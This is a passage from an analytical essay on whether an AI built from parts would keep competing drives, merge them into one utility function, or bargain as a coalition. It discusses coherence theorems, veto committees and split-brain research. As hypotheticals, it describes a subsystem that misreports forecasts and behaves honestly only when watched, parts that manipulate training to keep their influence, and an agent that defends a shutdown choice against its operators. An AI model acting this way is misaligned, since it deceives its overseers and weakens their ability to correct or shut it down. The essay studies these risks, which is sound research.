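This is a good argument against a mind that works by exhaustive calculation, but a weaker one against coherent values, which require only that some utility function describe the agent's preferences. A chess program doesn't check 10^88 sequences either, and it still has the single goal of winning. Not every change of behaviour involves a contradiction, either. Heylighen mentions that people eat without restraint when hungry and remember their diets when less hungry. One utility function can describe that if it gives a meal more value when the person is hungrier.

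### How the conflict could arise in a machine

Separate training signals are the simplest source of competing drives. Suppose the household robot's makers train its thrift part on the monthly gas bill and its obedience part on the owner's ratings. Training changes each part to raise its own score, regardless of the other's. During a mild autumn the owner asks for little heat, so the two parts seldom conflict and the makers see no sign of trouble. When a cold spell arrives, the thrift part still favours lowering the bill while the obedience part favours pleasing the owner, and neither has been trained to defer to the other. Both signals are also imperfect proxies for what the makers wanted, as sweetness is for nourishment, so the two parts can go wrong in different directions.

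Parts can also clash when they have the same purpose, because encapsulated modules don't check their conclusions against each other. Two parts of the robot might both aim to have the guest room warm when a guest arrives and to waste no gas otherwise. One can read the owner's calendar, which lists a guest for tonight. The other can read the owner's messages, including one from the guest about a cancelled train. The first keeps turning the heater on and the second keeps turning it off all evening, though neither has reasoned badly. Kurzban explains contradictory beliefs in much the same way. In Fodor's summary of the theory, from his review of Kurzban's book in the *London Review of Books* (2011), one module may believe P and another not-P while no module believes both, and a "press secretary" module tries to smooth over the difference in public.

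More worryingly, a part might protect its own influence. AI safety researchers treat this as a case of *subsystem alignment*, the problem of building an agent from parts that don't work against each other or the agent as a whole. For example, an agent that builds houses might create a subagent to build the stairs. If the subagent pursues only that goal, it may build stairs that don't suit the house. But if it must pursue the whole goal of building a good house, the agent gains little by splitting up the task. Engineers also don't design every part. Training searches a vast range of possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds may contain a part that plans towards its own goal, which happened to coincide with high scores.

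To defend its position, such a part would need a goal that extends beyond the task at hand, a model of the arbitrator or the training process good enough to predict what would increase or reduce its influence, and some action that made a difference. Suppose the robot's arbitrator gives thrift more weight whenever the forecast gas bill exceeds the budget, and the thrift part supplies the forecast. If training rewards that part for gas saved and not for accuracy, it will also reward exaggerated forecasts. A simple thrift part could learn to exaggerate by trial and error, while one that understood the arrangement could do so deliberately and forecast accurately whenever its makers were checking. Hendrycks compares subagents like this to company departments that make everyone else dependent on them.

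Minsky thought that evolution had protected human minds from direct takeovers by their parts. In a passage quoted in Kaj Sotala's LessWrong essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Minsky describes growing sleepy over a problem, imagining that a rival named Professor Challenger was about to solve it, and becoming angry enough to keep going. In Minsky's terms, Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep. Work had to act indirectly because it could not simply switch Sleep off, and a person who could do that would soon wear out their body. A machine has only the barriers that its makers or its training put there, and the Challenger story suggests that a resourceful part may find a way around them.

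### Weakness of will

The most familiar evidence for competing drives is weakness of will, or *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. People often drop a bad routine as soon as someone points out a better one, such as a quicker order for the daily chores, but sometimes they see the better option clearly and carry on as before. Sotala attributes such lapses to "subagent disagreement".

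Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia in which many brain systems submit bids for or against an action. A strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. In Sotala's example, a diner's hunger system is easily outbidding and suppressing the threat system when two velociraptors charge through the restaurant window. The threat system's bid surges, the basal ganglia begin to inhibit eating instead, and the diner runs. The bids are more evenly matched when someone is trying not to look at their phone. Boredom triggers a bid to look, strengthened by every interesting thing they have seen on the phone. A slower, goal-directed system bids to let the mind wander, but for the first few weeks its bid usually fails.

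Some bids carry extra weight. Sotala borrows the idea of "protectors" from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. An imaginary child, Eric, learns that it is unsafe to refuse a request, so he grows up saying yes to everything. When this overloads him, he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and then a third that makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each later protector deals with damage done by the earlier ones. Engineers who patched a robot with one overriding rule after another could produce something similar.

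Eric's story illustrates the theory but isn't evidence for it. Laboratory work on habits provides better support. Sotala quotes Peter Redgrave and colleagues (2010), who distinguish goal-directed control, which compares predicted outcomes, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response. Rats under chronic stress keep performing an action after its outcome has lost its value, as one would expect if the action came from a drive that the rest of the system can't correct.

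Sotala's theory allows for more coherence than its slogan suggests. Bids count for more when the concern behind them is more important, so the brain carries out "an implicit expected utility calculation". On this account, people fail to change because some of their subsystems doubt that the change would be an improvement. For example, unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the evidence against it comes from studies that the eater has only read about. The system as a whole may then be making a reasonable bet, and the feeling of weakness may belong to the subsystem that lost. Someone who paid $5 every morning for an app to block their phone and $5 every evening to unlock it, having learned nothing in between, would be harder to defend, because they would be like the professor who pays the dean and ends up back where they started.

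### Split-brain patients

Brain surgery provides a more drastic test of what happens when parts of a mind stop sharing information. The corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres in the human brain, connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control epilepsy that doesn't respond to other treatment. Much of the evidence about its role in human behaviour comes from these patients, as Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga explain in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*.

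Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began the classic experiments in the 1960s. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When the researchers briefly showed an object to the left of where a patient was looking, the patient reported seeing nothing but could pick out the object by touch with the left hand. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right hemisphere. From a set of pictures, the patient chose a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The patient explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, which seems to closely resemble what Kurzban's press secretary does. Some patients' hands opposed each other, with one doing up a button as the other undid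 it, though this usually faded with time.

Later research found more unity. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could respond to objects anywhere in the visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The patients still couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right, so their perception was divided although their responses were not. Brain scans described in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society showed that a complete cut eliminated most of the normal coordination between the hemispheres, although some networks for sensation and movement still seemed to be coordinated. The researchers then scanned patients during a film to investigate whether shared input alone could produce this apparent coordination. If it can, two parts of a machine might also look well coordinated until their inputs differ.

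The hemispheres need very little connection to work together. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) scanned adults whose callosum had been partly or completely cut. Patients with partial cuts kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres and showed no behavioural signs of disconnection, even with only 1 cm of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, intact. Only complete cuts caused sweeping disruption. This was surprising because the standard view was that different sections of the callosum support different abilities. A companion study, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients who had complete cuts with one who had only the splenium left. The researchers expected that patient to struggle with particular kinds of task, but found no disconnection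 in vision, touch, spatial judgement or language. This result comes from only one patient, but it agrees with the scans.

These findings weaken the argument that isolation would divide a modular mind. If a remnant of fibres can keep two hemispheres acting as one, a narrow channel between a machine's parts may be enough to stop them working from contradictory information. The findings have much less bearing on parts with different training signals, because the two hemispheres developed in the same body with the same history of rewards and remain connected to the same deeper structures that regulate hunger and sleep.

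### Rival ends, rival means and simple habits

In his review of Kurzban, Fodor argues that a mind needs an executive. People who believe P and believe Q usually believe both together, and they act on the combination. Modules that barely communicate would not do this, so Fodor thinks an executive has to draw the inferences. In his view, rational inference makes behaviour coherent, which explains why people so often succeed when a lot is at stake. The argument is persuasive about beliefs but less persuasive about desires, because an executive could combine everything a person believes about cheeseburgers and the person could still want both the burger and a healthy heart.

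Conflict between human drives may also reflect how the brain evolved. Natural selection couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, so it added new selectors to old ones, in creatures that had to keep themselves alive. Heylighen uses this point to deny that language models have drives of their own, since a model doesn't have to find food or repair its body, and it takes its goals from its users. It has "acquired preferences", and different prompts bring out different ones because the people who wrote its training text disagreed.

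Heylighen also expects selection to make AI submissive, since people keep the systems that please them. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfishness, because competition pushes companies to delegate more decisions, and agents with weaker scruples have more options and will tend to win. The outcome depends largely on what the people choosing the systems notice and care about. Users can easily abandon an unhelpful assistant, but a company may overlook an agent that breaks rules profitably. Even if Heylighen is right that machines lack any urge to survive, the conflict between the robot's thrift and obedience parts came from two training signals and didn't require such an urge.

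Many apparent conflicts are only about means. One way to check is to give both parts the same information and see whether they still conflict. The two parts fighting over the heater would stop once both had the message about the train, but a part that aims at thrift and one that aims at obedience would still conflict. Several of the standard examples look weaker by this test. Sotala's unconvinced subsystems disagree largely about what will happen. Hendrycks mentions people who want both to keep revising a paper and to release it, but they may just want to publish a good paper. The cheese campaigns are a better example, since facts about nutrition wouldn't have settled a dispute with an agency whose aim was to sell more dairy products. Means can also become ends, as when the subagent responsible for stairs stops considering the house as a whole.

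Calling a part a subagent may explain no more than calling it a heuristic. Sotala admits that calling the phone habit a subagent drastically simplifies what is really a neural pattern that responds to boredom with an intention to look at the phone. The rule "when bored, look at the phone" predicts the same behaviour. The two descriptions make different predictions when the usual means fail. If the phone is locked in a drawer, a subagent seeking entertainment will turn on the television or hunt for the key, while a habit will leave the person reaching into an empty pocket. By this test the stressed rats seem to act from habit, because an animal that ignores the value of an outcome isn't really pursuing it. Stubborn behaviour that feels from the inside like a rival will can therefore be evidence of a much simpler mechanism.

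Minsky's theory survives this objection because he never meant his agents to be little people. They are too simple to negotiate with each other, and Push Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, warns against regarding Minsky's societies as very much like human communities. Simple tendencies can compete for control of a body, but only a real subagent can deliberately protect its own influence, and the human evidence gives little reason to think that people contain subagents.

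### What competing drives would mean for risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that turns the whole world, including its people, into paperclips because making paperclips is its only goal. If a modular intelligence would have competing drives, such an outcome is less likely, because its other drives would oppose the plan. Heylighen therefore regards having multiple values as a source of balance and robustness.

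But the balance could be unstable. Suppose the robot's obedience part gives a setting of 22 degrees 6 more points than a setting of 20, while its safety and thrift parts together give it 7 fewer. The robot leaves the heating at 20. Then an upgrade makes the obedience part better at predicting the owner's annoyance, which raises its margin from 6 points to 8, and the robot turns up the heating, although nobody meant to change its priorities. A design that is safe only while its parts are about equally strong can fail when one of them improves faster than the rest. Tests may miss the problem, because a robot that behaves well while its safety part is dominant could behave quite differently once its thrift part takes over, and that switch may never happen during testing.

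Competing drives are more dangerous if the parts can plan. A part that expected to lose influence would have a reason to act while it was still in control, perhaps by changing the arbitrator or by steering the next round of training in its favour. The struggle could harm people even if no part was targeting them. Competing drives might also be temporary, since conflict is wasteful and a capable system may find ways to end it. If it ended because one part defeated all the others, the system would become the single-minded maximiser that competition was supposed to prevent, and its makers would have had no control over which part won.

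## The view that competing drives would merge into one set of preferences

A robot with conflicting drives for thrift and obedience might spend the evening switching a heater on and off, which burns gas and still leaves the guest cold. Both drives might be better satisfied if the robot kept the heater at 20 degrees. Many AI safety researchers infer that capable systems would outgrow such internal conflict. On this view, a system that could examine and alter itself would notice the waste, remove its cause, and end up with one set of preferences.

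The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to model their own workings and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will then clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, not the competing drives of a divided mind. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he derives several of these tendencies from the fact that most goals take physical and computational resources, so a system maximising expected utility will seek resources whatever its goal. But that derivation assumes the system already has a utility function. To show that a divided system would acquire one, Omohundro also needs the claim that inconsistent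 preferences are wasteful.

### What the coherence theorems prove

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a website that explains AI and mathematics, repeats Omohundro's example of a traveller whose preferences among three cities run in a circle. The traveller therefore wastes money on taxis, as Gustafsson's professor did on contracts. The example suggests that any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of outcomes must be following a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy open to it would have been better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. If this is true, and capable systems avoid dominated strategies, they will act as though they had a single utility function.

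The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it. The most famous is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The theorem links these conditions to a numerical representation and doesn't show that violating them leads to waste.

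Thornley found similar gaps in other arguments. "Dutch book" arguments use guaranteed losses to restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns dominated strategies, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also notes that Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation. That leaves money-pump arguments like Gustafsson's, which aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness. So the case for merging depends heavily on completeness, the condition that a system with several motivational parts seems most likely to violate.

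A more modest theorem does hold. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) describes a world without chance, in which an agent always knows the current state and cares only about the final one. Some policies in this world are optimal only if the agent values every final state equally. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict each other in a chain that links all the final states.

Suppose the robot could set the guest room to any temperature each hour but always left it as it was. This policy is optimal only if all temperatures are equally good. If the robot is right to stay at 18 degrees when it could switch to 22, then 18 must be at least as good as 22. If it is also right to stay at 22 when it could switch to 18, the reverse must be true as well, so the two are equally good. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of temperatures.

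The theorem needs the restriction to final states, because if the robot could also care about each hour along the way, some set of values would fit any policy. The proof also fails if the agent is unsure of the current state. The theorem sorts policies into two kinds but doesn't show why a system would move from one to the other. A robot whose parts blocked all of each other's proposals would leave the thermostat alone all night. It would not be maximising any interesting function of the final temperature, but it might not be losing anything either.

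### A committee in which every member has a veto

In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) makes a case for such systems, using the example of a committee choosing a pizza. One member prefers having pepperoni to not having it, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other feels the same about mushrooms. Any change needs both votes. The committee will swap plain cheese for pepperoni or for mushroom, and either of those for a pizza with both toppings. But it will not swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse, because one member would object.

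This committee's preferences are incomplete, so it keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. But nobody can use it as a money pump. If both members like money, a series of trades that ended with the original pizza and less cash would leave both worse off. At least one of those trades would have to make a member worse off, and that member would veto it.

Wentworth shows that a committee requiring unanimity can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. In the pizza case, the committee has two members, whose utilities can be written as a pair of numbers. Cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a change when neither member's utility falls and at least one member's rises. One member is enough for a complete ranking, but incomplete preferences need at least two.

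The committee describes a system's preferences, and the system needn't contain anything like members. A single module with a gap in its preferences would also fit the description. Wentworth nevertheless took the result as theoretical support for the idea that people contain negotiating subagents, and guessed that a complete scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers bargaining than a single optimiser.

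Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, but whether a market accepts a trade depends on who in it owns what. In one version, Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, and the price is three peppers to a mushroom. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Bob owns almost nothing, Alice accepts. If Bob owns 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Alice owns almost nothing, Bob refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so from outside, the market's preferences seem to have changed.

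The AI safety researcher Nate Soares disputed this example in a conversation with Wentworth that Soares later wrote up as a dialogue. Soares first answered that the market might have consistent preferences about who gets what, even if it had none about total peppers and mushrooms. Wentworth replied with two offers. The first would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms. The second would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice rejects the first and Bob rejects the second, although accepting both would leave the pair with 2 more peppers and the same number of mushrooms.

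Soares denied that smart traders would reject the offers. He argued that they would accept both, Alice would hand Bob a pepper, and each would end up one pepper ahead. A ban on side payments wouldn't stop them either. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will face one of two equally likely offers: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average. The veto committee can't be exploited, but it misses gains like these, and Soares expected any highly capable system to capture them.

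### How a contract closes the gap

Soares persuaded Wentworth. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Lorell and Wentworth both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They have no shared preference between anchovy and either of those toppings, because Lorell likes anchovy more than both and Wentworth likes it less than both. A utility function can't represent these missing preferences as ties. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal even though both people prefer pepperoni.

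In the original game, the pair receive several random offers to replace their current pizza, and either person can veto a swap. The arithmetic is easier with only one offer. Half the time they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. The other half they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so Wentworth's average utility is 1.5 and Lorell's is 2.

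Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which Wentworth agrees not to veto trades from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell agrees not to veto trades from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, raising Wentworth's average to 2 and Lorell's to 2.5. Each loses a little when the trade they would have vetoed goes through but gains more when the other one does. The net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both wanted.

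The simple contract fails if one case is much more common than the other. Suppose the mushroom case comes up 20% of the time and the anchovy case 80%. Giving up both vetoes would lower Lorell's average from 2.6 to 2.2, so Lorell wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery held at the signing. Wentworth gives up one veto for certain, and Lorell gives up the other with probability 1/4. They then get pepperoni 80% × 1/4 = 20% of the time and anchovy the other 80%. The share of anchovy is the same as without a contract, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Wentworth's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and Lorell's from 2.6 to 2.8.

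If the odds are known, such a lottery always exists. Anchovy becomes more common when Wentworth gives way and less common when Lorell does. Both effects vary smoothly with the probabilities, so the pair can choose probabilities that make the two effects cancel out.

Whichever way the draw goes, they now act like one agent. If Lorell gave up the veto, their joint ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If not, anchovy and pepperoni are still incomparable, but both now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so the same utility value can represent both. A shared value would no longer work if someone offered anchovy plus a dollar, which is better than anchovy but might still be incomparable to pepperoni. The pair would then have a reason to sign another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such contracts remain worthwhile until no cases like this are left, and that a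 single utility function can then represent the joint preferences. Which function the members reach depends on how they bargain and what they consider fair.

### Short-sightedness as the source of the waste

Thornley thinks the waste that Wentworth and Lorell attribute to gaps in preferences arises because their veto rule is applied to one swap at a time. Suppose the pair have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, Wentworth blocks the first swap and they stay with mushroom. Thornley proposes a "Caprice Rule", under which the pair never follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends somewhere better for at least one member and worse for none, and choose freely among the sequences that remain. This rules out keeping the mushroom pizza. They would accept the anchovy and either keep it or swap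 it for pepperoni, even though the gaps in their preferences remain.

This weakens the argument for merging. A far-sighted agent can avoid dominated strategies without closing its gaps. A short-sighted agent may miss out on pepperoni, but it doesn't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win.

Gustafsson rejects a closely related policy of never settling for something worse than an option one has already turned down. Suppose the pair give up pepperoni for anchovy and can then swap anchovy for mushroom. Thornley's policy forbids the second swap because they could have kept the pepperoni. Gustafsson answers that the pepperoni is no longer available and mushroom isn't worse than anchovy, so they have no reason to refuse. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but the prediction that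 machines will merge their drives is about what machines will do. A machine can follow a policy that some philosophers consider unjustified, and this one requires little more than a memory of rejected options.

Wentworth replied to Thornley that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. When the pair must decide about the anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley responded that an agent can treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow and apply the same rule to gambles. Thornley's example is someone who cares about love and money but has only a rough exchange rate between them, with love's weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and money getting the rest. A career in accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while one in music scores 10 and 0. Compare accounting with a gamble that gives a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of accounting with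 a raise, which scores 0 and 11. The gamble scores about 5.8 to accounting's 4 if love's weight is 0.6, but about 4.3 to accounting's 6 if it is 0.4. The person therefore has no preference between them, and choosing either is not a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a blunder in such cases. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains a trip to Cardiff and which a trip to Bangkok, and someone then adds a dollar to the left one. If the agent can't compare the two trips, even with a dollar added to one, then the left envelope isn't better than the right, however the coin landed. But the left envelope offers the same chance of each trip, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the left one. A committee that compared the envelopes separately for each result of the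 toss could fail to prefer the left one. Even this stricter standard allows some incomplete preferences, because taking the dollar doesn't require the agent to rank Cardiff against Bangkok.

### Petersen's theorems and Wentworth's reply

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the objection into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents using this rule can be invulnerable despite having incomplete preferences if they work backwards from the end of a decision problem, even under uncertainty. The result also holds for agents that make a fresh plan at every step, provided the chance of an event doesn't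 depend on what they intend to do after it.

So avoiding waste doesn't imply having a utility function. The gaps in an agent's preferences can also show up in its behaviour. Suppose an agent can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok, with or without free breakfast, but always prefers a trip with breakfast to the same trip without. Offered plain Cardiff, Cardiff with breakfast, and plain Bangkok, it may take either of the last two but never plain Cardiff. A utility function could explain this by giving Cardiff with breakfast and plain Bangkok the same number. Bangkok with breakfast would then have a higher number than both, so the agent should always choose it when offered all three, but it may well choose Cardiff with breakfast. Petersen used an abstract version of this case against a commenter, who replied that one can always find complete preferences that explain a decision after the fact, so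 one might as well build an agent with those.

The gaps in the agent's preferences might also close as it makes choices, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose an agent that chose plain Bangkok over Cardiff with breakfast is unexpectedly offered a swap from Bangkok to plain Cardiff. It has to refuse, because it would end up with plain Cardiff when it could have had Cardiff with breakfast, so in this case it acts as if it preferred Bangkok. Petersen shows that trammelling has a limit, at least when chance events play no part. If every Cardiff trip is comparable with every other Cardiff trip, and likewise for Bangkok, the agent will remain free to choose between at least one trip of each kind, however many unexpected options it meets. If those options bring no new outcomes, no gap closes.

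Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent chooses a plan at the start, perhaps arbitrarily, and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build a useful AI that still lets people switch it off. An AI with no preference between an early and a late shutdown should not spend resources to bring about either. Wentworth feared that an agent following the rule would settle on one of the two and then defend that choice against its operators. Petersen answered that the agent regards both as acceptable when it chooses and might choose differently next time. He added that Thornley's proposal has further rules to stop the agent from manipulating the switch. They did not settle whether a capable agent would actually continue to behave as if it had no preference between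 the two.

Both could be right about a modular system. A robot that followed Petersen's rule might plan on Monday to keep the guest room warm and stick to that plan all evening, then adopt a plan on Tuesday that saves gas. It would never waste fuel by reversing itself within an evening. A month's records could still show that it had never settled how much money comfort was worth, though anyone who watched it only on Monday would think it had a single goal.

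### What could bring a merger about

Wentworth and Lorell show that merging is possible when the options are finite and the members share the same beliefs and can make binding agreements. But for merging to happen, some mechanism must also detect the waste and be able to change the preferences that cause it.

Omohundro thinks the merging would happen through self-modification. An agent with a clear preference usually has a reason to protect it, because if it came to prefer something else it would stop pursuing what it now wants. Thornley admits that gaps lack this protection. An agent that can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok wouldn't count it as a loss if it came to prefer Cardiff, at least when it considers that pair of options alone. A self-modifying system might therefore close its gaps for simplicity or by accident. This makes the gaps fragile, but it doesn't show that the system would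 be driven to close them.

Training is the more concrete mechanism for current AI. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their example is oddly inconsistent, because the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They point out that this makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training algorithm shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. An algorithm that adjusts a network according to its total score over many games would favour changes that make it end up with pepperoni instead of mushroom, without the members having to negotiate.

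The strength of the pressure to merge depends on which opportunities the agent keeps missing. In a case Thornley describes, a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement on what it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so always choosing A or always choosing B doesn't reduce it. Training would push the agent toward a fixed choice only if one kind of missed opportunity were more common or mattered more than the other.

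The pressure to merge also depends on what the training measures. If the household robot's makers give it one score for the whole evening, switching the heater on and off lowers that score, so training will tend to eliminate the switching. If they train the thrift part on gas bills and the obedience part on the owner's ratings, neither signal measures the value of a joint compromise. Training on a single score also differs from the contract Wentworth and Lorell describe, which members sign only when all of them expect to gain. An algorithm that raises a total will sacrifice the thrift part's concerns entirely if that brings the highest score.

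Even if the drives merged completely, that would not determine what the system's preferences were. A utility function can cover the system's own conduct as well as the state of the world, so a robot could maximise one that gave a very low value to overriding its owner. It could also care only about a single house. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests that working out what sort of goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to have sometimes matters more than formally modelling its decision procedure.

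### Information and trust between the parts

If no outside process merges the drives, they have to merge themselves, and many couldn't. At the end of the dialogue with Soares, Wentworth remarked that none of these arguments would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but did not expect highly capable AI to share this weakness. Soares's expectation is more plausible for a team of capable agents than for a simple drive. A hunger signal can't foresee next week's choices or give up a veto in exchange for something later. A planner elsewhere in the system could arrange the exchange for it, but only if the planner could identify the drives involved and change how much influence they had.

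Parts that can negotiate also need similar beliefs. In the pizza example, suppose Lorell thinks the mushroom case comes up 20% of the time, while Wentworth thinks it's half the time. Wentworth will sign only if Lorell's probability of giving up the veto is more than half of Wentworth's own, and Lorell will sign only if it is less than half, so no lottery satisfies them both. Each would have signed with someone who shared their estimate. Encapsulated modules are likely to disagree in this way, like the two parts of the robot that read the calendar and the messages separately. Sharing the underlying information would often help. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that bets or insurance between the members might make a deal possible despite different beliefs.

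Someone also has to enforce the contract. After losing the draw, Lorell would do better to take the veto back when a pepperoni pizza is on offer. In the robot, the arbitrator could prevent this by ignoring objections that a part had agreed not to make. But if the thrift part kept its veto on evenings when its own forecast was over budget, it could exaggerate the forecast to get the veto back. The obedience part would have little reason to agree to this unless it could check the forecast against the meter.

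## The view that the parts would bargain without merging

Countries and companies can last for generations even though the people in them want different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, suspects that capable minds work in much the same way. He calls this view *coalitional agency*. It holds that a mind is a lasting coalition of subagents, which keep their own goals but accept a shared way of making decisions. Each subagent may itself be a coalition of smaller ones. The robot's thrift part would still care only about the gas bill, and its obedience part would still care only about the owner's wishes, but both might accept a rule that let the obedience part set the temperature in the evening and the thrift part set it overnight.

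In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo starts with what happens to an agent's goals as it learns. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven might become clever enough to conclude that souls and heaven don't exist. To keep the goal unchanged, the believer would have to act on increasingly strange hypotheticals in which heaven is real. They could instead adapt it, perhaps into the goal of avoiding torture while alive. Ngo treats the outcome as a bargain between an agent's existing goals and a further goal of making them more systematic. The agent ends up with one simple goal only if that further goal has overwhelming bargaining power.

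### Harsanyi's theorem and the cakes

The standard account of how rational agents would form a larger agent implies that they would merge. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members and the larger agent all maximise expected utility, and the larger agent respects the members' unanimous preferences, then it maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Suppose one coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or both get a coconut, and another decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Either toss gives Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one toss to the other and the pair must be indifferent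 too. If two coconuts have a value of 0, the first toss is worth half the value of pleasing both, and the second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the values of pleasing each alone. Since the pair has to agree with Ann whenever Bob is unaffected, the value of pleasing Ann alone is a fixed multiple of Ann's own utility.

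Loosening the conditions slightly doesn't change much. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if the whole departs from the parts' unanimous preferences by no more than a fixed amount, its utility function stays within half that amount of a weighted sum of theirs. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon cover incomplete preferences like those of the veto committee, replacing the single weighted sum with a set of broadly similar rules.

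Ngo finds this too rigid because a weighted sum leaves no room for the agents to care about fairness between them. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each values every extra cake equally, however many they already have. If the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, ten cakes for Alice score 6 and an even split scores 5, so Alice gets everything. Reversing the weights gives everything to Bob. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so a tiny incentive could be enough to give one of them all ten cakes. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

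A commenter replied that people whose utility is linear in cake would accept a lottery. Suppose each has $60, and it is equally likely that Alice's cakes will cost $10 and Bob's $12, or the reverse. If they shop separately, each gets 6 cakes or 5, an average of 5.5. If they pool their $120 and spend it all on whoever's cakes are cheaper, one gets 12 cakes and the other none, an average of 6, so both should accept. If extra cakes matter less to people who already have many, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can divide the cakes without a lottery.

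The commenter was right about ideal bargainers. Ngo accepted the point but answered that such deals are fragile when the bargainers can lie or leave. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about costs while bargaining, and whoever learned that no cakes were coming would want to leave. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, which would divert Bob's money to Alice.

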